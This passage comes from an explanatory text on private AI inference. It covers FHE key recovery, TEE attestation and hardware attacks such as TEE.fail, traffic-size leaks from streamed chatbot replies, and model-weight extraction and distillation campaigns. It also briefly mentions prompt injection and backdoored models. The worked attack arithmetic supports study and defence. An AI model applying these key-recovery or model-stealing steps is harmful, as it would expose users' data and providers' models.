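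A more serious danger is that an attacker who sees decrypted results can recover the secret key. In 2021 the cryptographers Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that this can happen with CKKS even when it passes the standard secrecy game, because decryption returns the noise along with the answer. Suppose the applicant publishes the unrounded score, 11.25, and someone has a copy of the ciphertext (279, 178). That person multiplies 11.25 by 20 to recover 225 and solves 178 − 279k = 225 modulo 1000. The only solution is k = 7, and with it they can read every other message encrypted with that key.

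The standard security game does not cover this attack because its attacker never sees decrypted results. This omission matters little for an exact scheme, where the attacker learns nothing from an honestly computed result that they could not work out from the messages and the function. In CKKS, the decrypted result also contains the noise, which was the only thing protecting the key.

Publishing only the rounded score, 11, would have hidden most of the noise. A more general defence is to add new random noise to a result before sharing it. Posting a reply from Bel-0 is probably safe, since turning decrypted numbers into words also rounds them.

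Neither rounding nor extra noise helps if the server is malicious. It could ignore the application and return the pair (20, 0), which decrypts to −140, or 860 modulo 1000, and gives a score of exactly 43. Only 20 of the thousand possible keys (7, 57, 107 and so on up to 957) give that score. If the server answers a second application with (1, 0), the device gets 993, which rounds to a score of 50. Of those 20 keys, only the key 7 gives a score of 50, so a device that reports both scores to the lender reveals its key. Yu and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, assume a semi-honest server, which would never send such a pair. A chat user is less exposed than a loan applicant because the answer can stay on the user's device. A lender has to learn the score before it can pay out the loan, so an applicant who wants to keep the key safe also needs some assurance that the server ran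 the agreed formula.

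## Cloud assistants that run inside protected hardware

Bel-0 computes on prompts its server cannot read, which makes it about 70 times slower than an ordinary model. Apple, Meta and Google promise similar confidentiality but use a faster method. Their servers decrypt the prompt and run the model on the plain text, but only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that shields running code and data from the machine's operator.

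Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Meta's Private Processing summarises unread WhatsApp messages and suggests wording for new ones. It also runs the text-only Incognito Chat. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that Meta plans a Side Chat to give private help inside existing conversations. Google's *Private AI Compute* says that the company's system makes suggestions and summarises recordings on Pixel phones. All three companies promise to keep users' data confidential even from themselves.

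### The path of a request

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's technical overview, describes what happens when a phone needs help from the cloud.

1. The phone assembles the prompt, the name of the model it wants and some settings. Apple's load balancer offers it a short list of machines that are probably free. The load balancer doesn't know who is asking, because a relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
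2. The phone checks each machine's attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code the machine is running. It rejects any machine whose code does not appear in Apple's public log.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the machines that passed the check can decrypt it.
4. One of them decrypts the request and runs the model.
5. The machine returns an encrypted answer and deletes the user's data.

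Unlike FHE, the system holds the prompt in memory in readable form at step 4, so the prompt's confidentiality depends on what other software can run on the machine. Apple left out remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, and lets only a fixed set of metrics leave the machine. The machine also discards its disk encryption keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

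### What the phone checks

Meta gives more detail about attestation in Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper it last updated in October 2026. Slightly simplified, the processor signs three things:

report = (hash of the code, hash of the machine's public key, nonce)

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. The nonce is a random number that the phone has just chosen.

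Suppose the lender's formula runs on such a machine. If the server changes a weight, the program's hash changes too, and the applicant's phone does not send the application. Under FHE alone, the applicant would not notice the change. Attestation therefore gives code identity as well as secrecy, while FHE alone does not give code identity. If the hardware works as its maker says, the applicant also gets correct computation.

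The other two items prevent substitutions. Without the public key in the report, the host could pass on a genuine report with its own key and read whatever the phone encrypted. Without the nonce, the host could replay an old report. The security firm Trail of Bits found the replay weakness when it audited Meta's system before launch, and the current white paper describes a nonce that prevents such replays.

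The security of hashes, signatures and encryption relies on standard problems that are assumed to be hard to solve. These tools can't show that the processor measured the code correctly, that it keeps other software out of the protected memory, or that nobody has extracted its signing key. The user has to trust the chip maker for those guarantees. WhatsApp includes AMD's root key in the app and accepts reports whose signatures trace back to that key. Meta treats collusion with its hardware vendors as out of scope.

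In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier says TEEs are attractive because they separate who runs the chip from who secures it. Meta's system has this separation because it runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. PCC in its original form does not, because Apple designs the chip, writes the operating system and runs the data centre. An outside observer monitors Apple's inspection of new servers, but there is still little separation to protect a user who distrusts Apple. Google's system has partial separation, with AMD processors at the front and Google's own chips running the model.

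In 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that, for components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Anyone forging an attestation would then have to defeat all of them, which is arguably better than relying on Apple alone. Apple planned to phase in its full protections during a summer preview.

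### Public logs of software

A hash is of little use to a phone unless somebody knows what the hashed program does. Apple therefore records the hash of every Private Cloud Compute (PCC) release in an append-only log and publishes the software within 90 days. To read one person's prompts, Apple would have to log a malicious version, and it couldn't remove the entry later without detection.

This method can catch misconduct, but it can be slow. A bad release could run for weeks before outsiders received a copy, and they would then have to find the fault mostly in compiled code, because Apple publishes only part of the source.

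Meta's log is weaker. Cloudflare keeps it, and Meta says it has no Merkle tree, the structure of linked hashes that lets anyone check that old entries are still there, so users have to trust Cloudflare to keep them. Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers but keeps the models and system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) private. Outsiders can confirm which model file is in use by its hash, but they cannot examine the file.

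Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) offers even less. The phone checks the first server, and Google's internal systems check the machines behind it against internal reference values. Google publishes hashes of the programs and promised in November 2025 to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. It also commissioned NCC Group's *Google Private AI Compute Review* (2025), on which ten consultants spent 100 person-days. The review was substantial but did not cover the underlying AMD platform.

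### Attested code can still misbehave

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is correct or safe. If the lender publishes its formula with a mistyped weight, the log contains the hash of the faulty program and every check passes. A language model that gives bad medical advice or has a backdoor would also pass.

A subtler problem arises when a program reads something that the hash does not cover. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability". The full report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), lists several cases. The host could compromise a protected machine through its environment variables (settings passed to a program when it starts), and could insert code into the tables that describe the hardware to the operating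 system. In both cases, the attested software was genuine. Meta has patched the flaws that broke WhatsApp's privacy model.

Some data also leaves the protected hardware by design. When a question needs current information, the model in Private Processing writes a search query and sends it in plain text to Meta, which forwards it to a search engine. Meta removes the user's identity, shows the user each query and lets people turn the feature off. It also limits queries to 100 characters and five per prompt, partly because of prompt injection. That still allows 500 characters per prompt, enough for a name and a diagnosis. Web search also seems to contradict Meta's argument, elsewhere in the same white paper, that prompt injection exposes nothing to outsiders because the features share data with nobody.

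Availability is outside the guarantee as well. Meta acknowledges that a malicious host can still shut the protected machine down.

### Attacks on the hardware

Processors in these systems encrypt the data they write to memory, because someone who opens the server can tap the connection between the two. In October 2025, researchers showed that this encryption is too weak on current Intel and AMD servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the device they used, which sits between processor and memory and records the traffic. They built it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

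The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always gives the same ciphertext. The secrecy game described earlier would have exposed this weakness. An observer can see when a value recurs, and the pattern can reveal a secret key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel's older design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave this up on servers to increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

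The team recovered attestation keys from Intel machines that were fully updated and officially trusted. Anyone with such a key can forge a signed report that any program is running on any machine, which defeats the phone's check. The team also ran GPU workloads with no protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation, and extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips.

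Battering RAM, another attack disclosed in 2025, also needs a device inside the server. It makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location and exploits the same deterministic encryption. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that needs only software, not physical access. It recovered the secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys. AMD combines that secret with the firmware's version number, so anyone who has it should be able to make an outdated machine look current.

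Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. SecurityWeek reported that both companies published advisories, but SC Media found that neither intended to issue mitigations. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update could repair the memory encryption, so a fix requires new processors. In the meantime, Chuang and colleagues advise customers to make sure they trust their cloud provider, although the technology is sold as removing the need for that trust.

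The team attacked blockchain services and tools for hosting applications, not the three assistants, but the results are relevant to them. Trail of Bits had found that WhatsApp's attestation was not tied to Meta's own machines, so someone who extracted a key from an AMD server at home might have been able to impersonate one of Meta's. The October 2026 white paper lists authorised host identities in the public log, which should close that gap. Apple keeps a similar ledger of the Google hardware in PCC. Both measures confine the problem to servers in guarded data centres, but users must still trust the operator, which controls the guards.

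Meta also acknowledges that neither the memory of its NVIDIA H100 GPUs nor the links between them are encrypted. For protection, it relies on tight packaging, high data speeds and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping the links. That may be adequate today, but people made a similar argument about server memory when a tap was thought to cost $170,000.

Apple's threat model, unlike the chip makers', includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access. Apple takes detailed images of server components before sealing the machines, and it limits what a single compromised machine can reveal. If Private Cloud Compute had 10,000 machines, and each phone encrypted its request so that only 50 of them, chosen evenly, could decrypt it, one compromised machine could decrypt at most one request in 200. The attacker could not choose which users' requests to decrypt, as long as the load balancer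 and the relay keep identities hidden.

### The dispute over private messages

In September 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, questioned whether cloud assistants in protected hardware belong in private messaging. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) start from end-to-end encryption, which mathematically guarantees that the company carrying a message cannot read it. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the device, but they doubt that trusted execution environments (TEEs) solve the privacy problem when processing moves to a company's server.

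EFF also wants messaging apps to give users an accessible way to disable AI access, and to prevent AI features from leaking conversations automatically. WhatsApp meets part of this, since its AI features are optional and a privacy setting can keep a chat out of them. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, written by dkg for the American Civil Liberties Union, goes further and calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. dkg advises anyone who wants AI in their chats to run it locally.

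Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, argues that cloud chatbot users who don't feel safe asking about a worrying symptom may not ask, and so lose the benefit of an answer. He supports legal protection for conversations with AI but thinks it needs a technical basis beyond a provider's promise. In *PCC* (2024), independent engineers at Trail of Bits judged Apple's design far better than many existing ones, but cautioned that Apple could keep its promise to retain nothing only if it never trained on the data.

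Much of the disagreement comes from comparing these assistants with different alternatives. For someone with a medical question, they are much more private than an ordinary chatbot, because reading the prompt takes a hardware attack or a malicious release that leaves a public trace. But the EFF's doubt is well founded for private messages. Only the members' phones can decrypt a WhatsApp group's messages until one member asks for a summary. Everyone's messages are then processed in plain text on a server in Meta's building, protected by hardware that Meta's vendors do not defend against physical attack.

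### What encrypted traffic still shows

Nobody needs to touch the server to learn something about a conversation. Web traffic normally travels under TLS, the standard encryption between a browser or app and a server, and TLS leaves lengths visible:

size of ciphertext = size of message + a constant

If the lender sends its decision as a single encrypted word, anyone watching the network can tell "approve" from "refuse" by the size of the message, because "approve" is one character longer.

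Chatbots reveal much more because they usually stream answers one or a few tokens at a time, so an observer sees a long sequence of packet sizes and delays. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these sequences reveal the topic of a prompt. They collected encrypted traffic from 28 models, asking each one 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, 100 times each, and up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations and tested them on wordings the classifiers had not seen.

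The study measures success by precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall, the share of conversations on the topic that are flagged. The score below combines the two over all possible thresholds, and random guessing would get about 50 per cent.

| Provider and model | Best score | Estimated tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 1.0 |
| xAI Grok 3 mini beta | 99.9% | 1.0 |
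| DeepSeek R1 | 99.4% | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 Plus | 99.1% | 4.4 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 1.0 |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 6.0 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 17.7 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 2.2 |

The study also covered models hosted by Microsoft, Groq and Lambda. Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97 per cent. All the measurements predate the providers' fixes, and newer models have replaced many of those tested.

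Real surveillance would be harder, because few people ask about any given topic. Microsoft (2025) describes an observer who watches 10,000 random conversations, one of which is on the target topic. For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or project that this observer would catch 5 to 20 per cent of target conversations with no false positives.

Both the paper and Microsoft's summary concede that this projection deserves caution. For three OpenAI models, precision drops from 100 to 10.5 per cent when recall rises from 20 to 50 per cent. One false alarm among about 2,300 background conversations would produce exactly this drop, so "100 per cent" seems to mean no false alarms in a sample of roughly that size. Such a sample could easily contain no false alarms even if the true rate were one in 1,000, which would give about ten false alarms for every real conversation on the topic. An internet provider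 could still use these results to draw up a list of people to watch more closely, particularly if the same person kept appearing on it.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, where they worked unusually poorly. Adding random text to each message cut the attack's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. Sending five tokens at a time cut it from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent, but worked much better for most other models. Inserting fake messages cut it from 98.1 to 93.3 per cent and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

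The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length, and Mistral does something similar. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on its own service. That view is more plausible than the score of 92.9 per cent suggests, because in the main experiment a model with a similar score kept its projected precision only at the lowest recall tested, 5 per cent. Users can also protect themselves by turning streaming off where a service allows it, which leaves only the total length and delay to observe.

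Running the model inside a TEE doesn't remove this leak, since the messages still have to cross the network. The operator also becomes a possible observer, because it can no longer read the text but still carries the traffic. Trail of Bits found that Private Processing did not mask the size of the model's output. Meta's current design hides the size of traffic to the models that classify users' messages, so that its staff can't infer the result. In Google's system, NCC Group found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' network addresses, which could identify users under certain conditions. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google rated the risk low because the traffic from so many simultaneous users adds a significant amount of noise.

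## Private inference services whose clients try to copy the model

The tools described so far protect a user's data from the company that runs the model. Companies also need to protect their models from users. A lender may have spent years fitting its scoring formula to repayment records, and a competitor could skip that work by signing up as an ordinary client and copying the formula.

A model's weights can leak through the file that stores them, the messages exchanged in a private inference protocol, or the model's answers. Encryption protects stored files well, and better protocols can prevent leaks through the messages. The answers are harder to protect because the client pays to receive them.

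### Encrypted weight files

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model file format that makes a copied file useless without a key. It extends Safetensors, a common format that starts with a readable header listing the name, shape and position of each tensor (a table of weights), followed by the weights themselves. CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor with its own random key and encrypts those keys with a master key. The header is digitally signed but stays readable, so existing software can still find one tensor without decrypting the rest.

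To load the model, the software fetches the master key, for example from a server called a key broker. The broker first checks a policy in the file's header, which might require an attestation report from approved hardware. A company could therefore post the encrypted file publicly and still control who uses the model.

The protection ends when the model is loaded. The processor needs plain weights for its arithmetic, so the software decrypts each tensor on first use and keeps the plain version in memory, where a customer with a valid key and full control of the machine can copy it. Zhu, Li and colleagues assume an attacker who has the file but not the keys, which describes a thief better than a paying customer. To protect the weights from customers, the lender would have to require a TEE, with the hardware weaknesses described in the previous section, or keep the model on its own server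 and sell only the answers.

The format adds only 178 KB to the file for a model with 32 billion weights. Loading that model with the PyTorch library took 95 seconds instead of 1.6, though the encryption was not the main reason. When the researchers profiled one large tensor, decryption took about 14 per cent of the loading time, and the prototype spent nearly all the rest copying and converting data.

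### Clients who break the protocol

Suppose the lender keeps its weights on its own servers and uses a private inference protocol so that applicants don't have to reveal their finances. The protocol's messages depend on the weights. In the FHE example, the server's reply revealed the weights unless the lender added extra noise. Protocols based on secret sharing had a more serious leak, which a client could exploit by deviating from the protocol.

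A neural network alternates between linear layers, which compute weighted sums like the lending formula, and nonlinear steps. The most common nonlinear step in the networks these protocols were designed for is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. ReLU makes copying difficult because it discards information, so the next layer receives 0 whether a sum is −1 or −50. Without the nonlinear steps, the whole network would reduce to one linear formula, which is easy to solve.

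In many of these protocols, the client and the server each hold one share of every intermediate value. Suppose the lending formula is one unit inside a larger network and is followed by ReLU. If a client submits x = (0, 1), the formula gives −1. Arithmetic is modulo 101 and numbers above 50 count as negative, so −1 appears as 100.

1. The server holds the share 60 and the client holds 40, which add up to 100.
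2. The client secretly adds 5 to its share. The shares now add up to 105, which is 4.
3. The two parties compute ReLU together. Since 4 is positive, it passes through unchanged, and they receive fresh shares of it, say 30 and 75.
4. The client subtracts 5 from its new share and gets 70. The shares add up to 100 again, which is −1.

In an honest run, ReLU would have output 0. The client has in effect bypassed ReLU, and by doing this throughout the network, it can turn the model into a system of linear equations and solve for the weights.

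*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describes this attack. It needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box method, which uses only inputs and answers. (The conference slides for *Muse* give the lower figure as 24.) It also recovered the weights exactly rather than approximately, and worked on networks 100 times deeper. *SEEK* (2022) describes a related attack on protocols that use FHE for the linear layers and MPC for the nonlinear ones, in which the client shifts internal values and watches how the final answer changes.

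The security proofs of the older protocols were still correct, since they covered only semi-honest clients, who follow the protocol. Semi-honesty was a poor assumption for a public service, because its many clients can easily stay anonymous, while the provider is a single company with a reputation to lose.

### Authenticated shares

Muse also contains a defence, which gives the client a tag for each share that it cannot recompute if it changes the share. In a simple version, the server picks two secret numbers, α and β, and the client receives

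tag = α × share + β

With α = 17 and β = 30, the share 40 has the tag 17 × 40 + 30 = 710, which is 3 modulo 101. To pass off 45 as its share, the client has to raise the tag by 5α, to 88. But the client doesn't know α, and it can't rule out any of the 101 possible values, because each one gives a tag of 3 for some β. A forgery therefore has a 1 in 101 chance of succeeding, and a real system uses a modulus large enough to make that chance negligible.

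The protocol computes ReLU with a garbled circuit, which is a scrambled version of a small program. The client can run it only with the right random labels for its input, and Muse releases those labels only for a share whose tag is valid.

Muse extends the semi-honest protocol Delphi, which makes Delphi a good baseline for measuring Muse's overhead. After the client submits its input, Muse takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as Delphi and uses about 1.4 times the communication. The preparation before each query uses about 20 times Delphi's communication, according to the slides. This probably explains why *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) puts Muse's resource use at 15 times Delphi's or more.

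Later designs removed much of this overhead. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) redesigned the ReLU step. It needs less than a twentieth of Muse's communication and runs up to 11.4 times faster. SIMC 2.0 keeps the authenticated shares but computes only the sign of each input inside the garbled circuit. It then multiplies the input by the sign using a more efficient method, since ReLU(t) = t × sign(t), where sign(t) is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. It also has faster linear layers, and runs 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than SIMC. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) uses no garbled circuits and reports up to 94 per cent less communication than SIMC. All these tests used image classifiers, which are small compared with modern language models, and all these protocols still assume a semi-honest server.

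Fang and colleagues also found that SIMC could leak if engineers combined it with reusable garbled circuits, which save work across queries. The client could then learn the inputs and outputs of each ReLU step. In their experiment, ordinary linear regression on such values recovered one layer's weights with a mean squared error below 0.0001. SIMC as published doesn't reuse its circuits, so its proof still holds, but reusing them later to speed it up could bring back the leak that the tags were meant to prevent.

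### Splitting a model between two machines

Some companies would like to run most of a model on the customer's device, which is cheaper than running it in the cloud. In theory they could obfuscate the model, scrambling the program so that it still runs but nobody can read the weights. Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, cite an estimate that obfuscating a single AND of 32 bits takes 23.5 minutes and produces an 11.6 GB program. They propose splitting each table of weights into two tables that add up to the original, with one kept on a trusted server and the other on the device.

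The lending formula can also be part of a larger network, with the inputs 4 and 2 coming from an earlier layer. The server keeps the weights (2, −1) and the constant 1, and the device holds (1, −1).

1. In advance, the server picks a random mask, (50, 70), and applies the device's weights to it, which gives 50 − 70 = −20.
2. The server adds the mask to the inputs and sends the device (54, 72).
3. The device applies its weights and returns 54 − 72 = −18.
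4. The server subtracts −20, which leaves 2. Its own part of the formula gives 2·4 − 2 + 1 = 7, and the total is 9, the correct score.

The mask is fresh each time, so the device sees only random numbers. Without it, the device would see each layer's input and output, and after enough queries its owner could solve for the missing weights. Jain and colleagues prove that the device learns nothing from the protocol except the model's input, the final answer and the weights it already had. Their proof does not assume that any computational problem is hard to solve.

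The server can also check the device's work by comparing random combinations of the returned numbers with values prepared in advance. For a network of L layers, a modulus p and k checks per layer, a wrong result passes with probability at most L/p^k. With 32 layers, a modulus near 2^31 and two checks per layer, this bound is about one in 2^57.

The theorem depends on the split being "safe", meaning that the device's weights give an attacker no real advantage over querying the whole model. Jain and colleagues define this property but don't prove that any particular split has it. In their recommended split, which they call a heuristic, the server keeps the components that contribute most to each table. The saving is also smaller than it seems, because step 1 takes as much multiplication as step 3 and the server must repeat step 1 for every query, although it can do so at a quiet time.

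### Copying the formula with three queries

Suppose the lender has encrypted its files and uses a protocol that is secure against malicious clients. A client asks for the scores of three invented applicants.

| Income x1 | Debt x2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |

The first score is the constant in the formula. The second score is 3 higher than the first, so the weight on income is 3. The third is 2 lower than the first, so the weight on debt is −2. The client now has the whole model. Recovering a linear formula with n inputs this way takes n + 1 queries. A trusted party computing s(x) would have given the same three answers, so the client's attack doesn't violate the simulator definition.

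If the lender returned only "approve" or "refuse", the client could still set the debt to 0 and search for the lowest income that wins approval, halving the range each time. Starting from a range of 0 to 10, the client can locate the threshold of 3 to within about 100 dollars in ten queries. Ten more with a debt of 3 locate a threshold of 5. These two points determine the line 3x1 − 2x2 = 9, which separates approvals from refusals. The client can't tell whether the weights are 3 and −2 or 6 and −4, but both pairs lead to the same decisions. The coarser answers increase the number of queries needed for a nearly perfect copy from three to twenty.

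### Part of a commercial language model

In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used similar algebra on commercial language models, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model's last layer turns a list of hidden numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden list, so the scores can't all vary independently. Imagine a model with two hidden numbers, u and v, and three tokens that score u, v and u + v. The third score is always the sum of the first two, so someone who collects lists of scores such as (3, 1, 4) and (2, 5, 7) can deduce that they come from only two hidden numbers.

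The team spent less than $20 to recover the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to a change of coordinates in the hidden vector. They also found the dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden vector and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. They did not recover any earlier layers.

OpenAI returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token they chose. Researchers raised the scores of one token after another so that each appeared among the returned results, until they had the full list of probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, and OpenAI stopped letting customers' adjustments affect the probabilities it returned.

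Private inference can undo this fix. Many of the encrypted systems described earlier send the client the full list of scores so that it can choose the token. If a model's hidden list has 4,096 numbers, as Llama's does, a client should be able to recover the last layer from a little over 4,096 of these score lists, and it gets one with every token. To prevent this, a provider with a proprietary model would need to choose the token under encryption, as Bel-0 does.

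### Distillation

A competitor can copy much of a large language model's behaviour through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation doesn't require the original model's weights, and nobody has shown how to recover all the weights of a large language model from its answers. When a competitor distils a model, the weights stay secret and the encryption holds, but the owner loses much of what that secrecy was meant to protect.

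In February 2026 three American developers reported that others were trying to copy their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). According to Lawfare, Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries. Just Security reported that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

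Later reports gave higher numbers. Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity up to August. According to ThePrint, the company had by then disrupted attacks from seven China-based labs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* puts Alibaba's total at 151 million queries.

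The US government has taken the companies' side. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a White House accusation from April. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and called distillation the core of those companies' strategy.

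Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress and points out that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common but objects to fake accounts and broken terms of service, so Tian's point doesn't rebut its complaint.

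Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, though, because it consists of network addresses and account records that the companies hold. The agencies' advisory also mistakenly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

Many separate companies report large-scale distillation, so it has very probably taken place. It is less clear how much the copiers gained. The agencies write of "billions of tokens", while large models learn from trillions. However, a strong model's worked answers to hard problems are far more useful per token than ordinary web text. Axios reports that even Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last.

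### Defences outside cryptography

Since a secure protocol gives clients the model's answers unaltered, providers have to limit copying by other methods. Encrypting the queries, as Bel-0 does, affects some of these methods much more than others.

| Defence | Main weakness | If the server cannot read the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser answers | More queries make up for the missing detail | Still possible, but the server must do the rounding under encryption |
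| Rate limits | The copier opens more accounts | Still possible |
| Identity and payment checks | Resellers stand between provider and copier | Still possible, unless the service also hides who is asking |
| Contracts | The copier may be abroad or unidentified | Still possible, but misuse is harder to prove |
| Searching prompts for signs of copying | Copiers mix in ordinary requests | Impossible |
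| Altering answers to suspected copiers | Honest customers may get altered answers | Much harder, because the provider has less to base a suspicion on |

Rate limits do little to stop a copier with enough accounts. The 29 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba average about 1,160 per account, or roughly 13 to 20 a day, which a busy legitimate user could easily exceed. Anthropic describes resellers that replace each banned account with a new one. One network, it says, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying with other customers' requests. A contract with such a reseller is unlikely to bind the laboratory that uses it to copy the model.

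The copying shows up in the content of the prompts, which a server that receives only ciphertexts can't read. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest copying. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, and such explanations make good training data.

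A provider of encrypted inference can still see payments, timing and network addresses. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and synchronised traffic among DeepSeek's accounts, and it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. An encrypted service could observe the same patterns, but without reading the prompts it would have a harder time telling a copier from a large company whose staff all start work at the same time.

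As a compromise, a program inside a TEE's protected hardware could examine the prompts and release only a warning. But the strongest sign of copying is repetition across many accounts, and a system like Apple's deletes each request after answering it and hides who sent it. Its designers would have to give up some of that privacy to catch copiers.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers, so that the harvested data is less useful. This conflicts with the goal of correct computation, because a provider that has promised to run a particular model would break that promise whenever it altered an answer. A customer wrongly suspected of copying might never find out that the answers had been altered.

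In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. That is a large improvement if it lasts, but the company can measure only the campaigns it knows about. A 99 per cent cut would still leave 290,000 of the 29 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba, almost twice as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

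## Secure aggregation in federated learning and poisoned updates

The models in the previous sections were already trained. Training also raises a confidentiality problem, because the most useful records often belong to people or companies that won't hand them over. Federated learning trains one model on many parties' data without collecting it. A server sends the current weights to a group of clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client briefly trains the model on its own records and returns an update, which lists the resulting changes to the weights. The server averages the updates, adjusts the weights and starts another round.

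An update can still reveal information about the records it was computed from. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017) that someone who inspects a phone's update to a keyboard model can sometimes learn individual words the user typed. They address this with secure aggregation, an MPC protocol that reveals only the sum of many parties' contributions. The server may still learn that someone in the group typed a word, but not who typed it.

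### Masks that cancel

Suppose three lenders want to improve a shared model's weight on income, currently 3, without pooling their borrowers' records. The lenders' individual updates would change it by 2, 5 and −1 hundredths. The sum is 6 hundredths and the average is 2, so the new weight should be 3.02.

Each pair of lenders first agrees on a secret number, called a mask. Lenders 1 and 2 agree on 7, lenders 1 and 3 on −4, and lenders 2 and 3 on 10. In each pair, the lower-numbered lender adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

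| Lender | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | + 7 + (−4) | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | − 7 + 10 | 8 |
| 3 | −1 | − (−4) − 10 | −7 |

The server adds 5, 8 and −7 and gets 6, the correct sum, because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

Masks this small would hide little, so real clients draw them at random modulo a large number. If the lenders work modulo 1,000 with masks of 412, 873 and 256, they send 287, 849 and 870. These add up to 2,006, which is again 6 modulo 1,000. Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, whatever the update was.

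A real update may contain millions of numbers, and each needs its own mask. Each pair of clients therefore agrees only on a short seed, which both expand into the same long list of random-looking numbers. They agree on the seed using Diffie–Hellman key agreement, through a server that sees all their messages. For example, working modulo 101, lender 1 picks a secret key of 8 and publishes 2^8, which is 54. Lender 2 picks 5 and publishes 2^5, which is 32. Lender 1 then computes 32^8, lender 2 computes 54^5, and both get 36. With numbers of realistic size, cryptographers assume that nobody who sees only the two published numbers can feasibly find the shared one.

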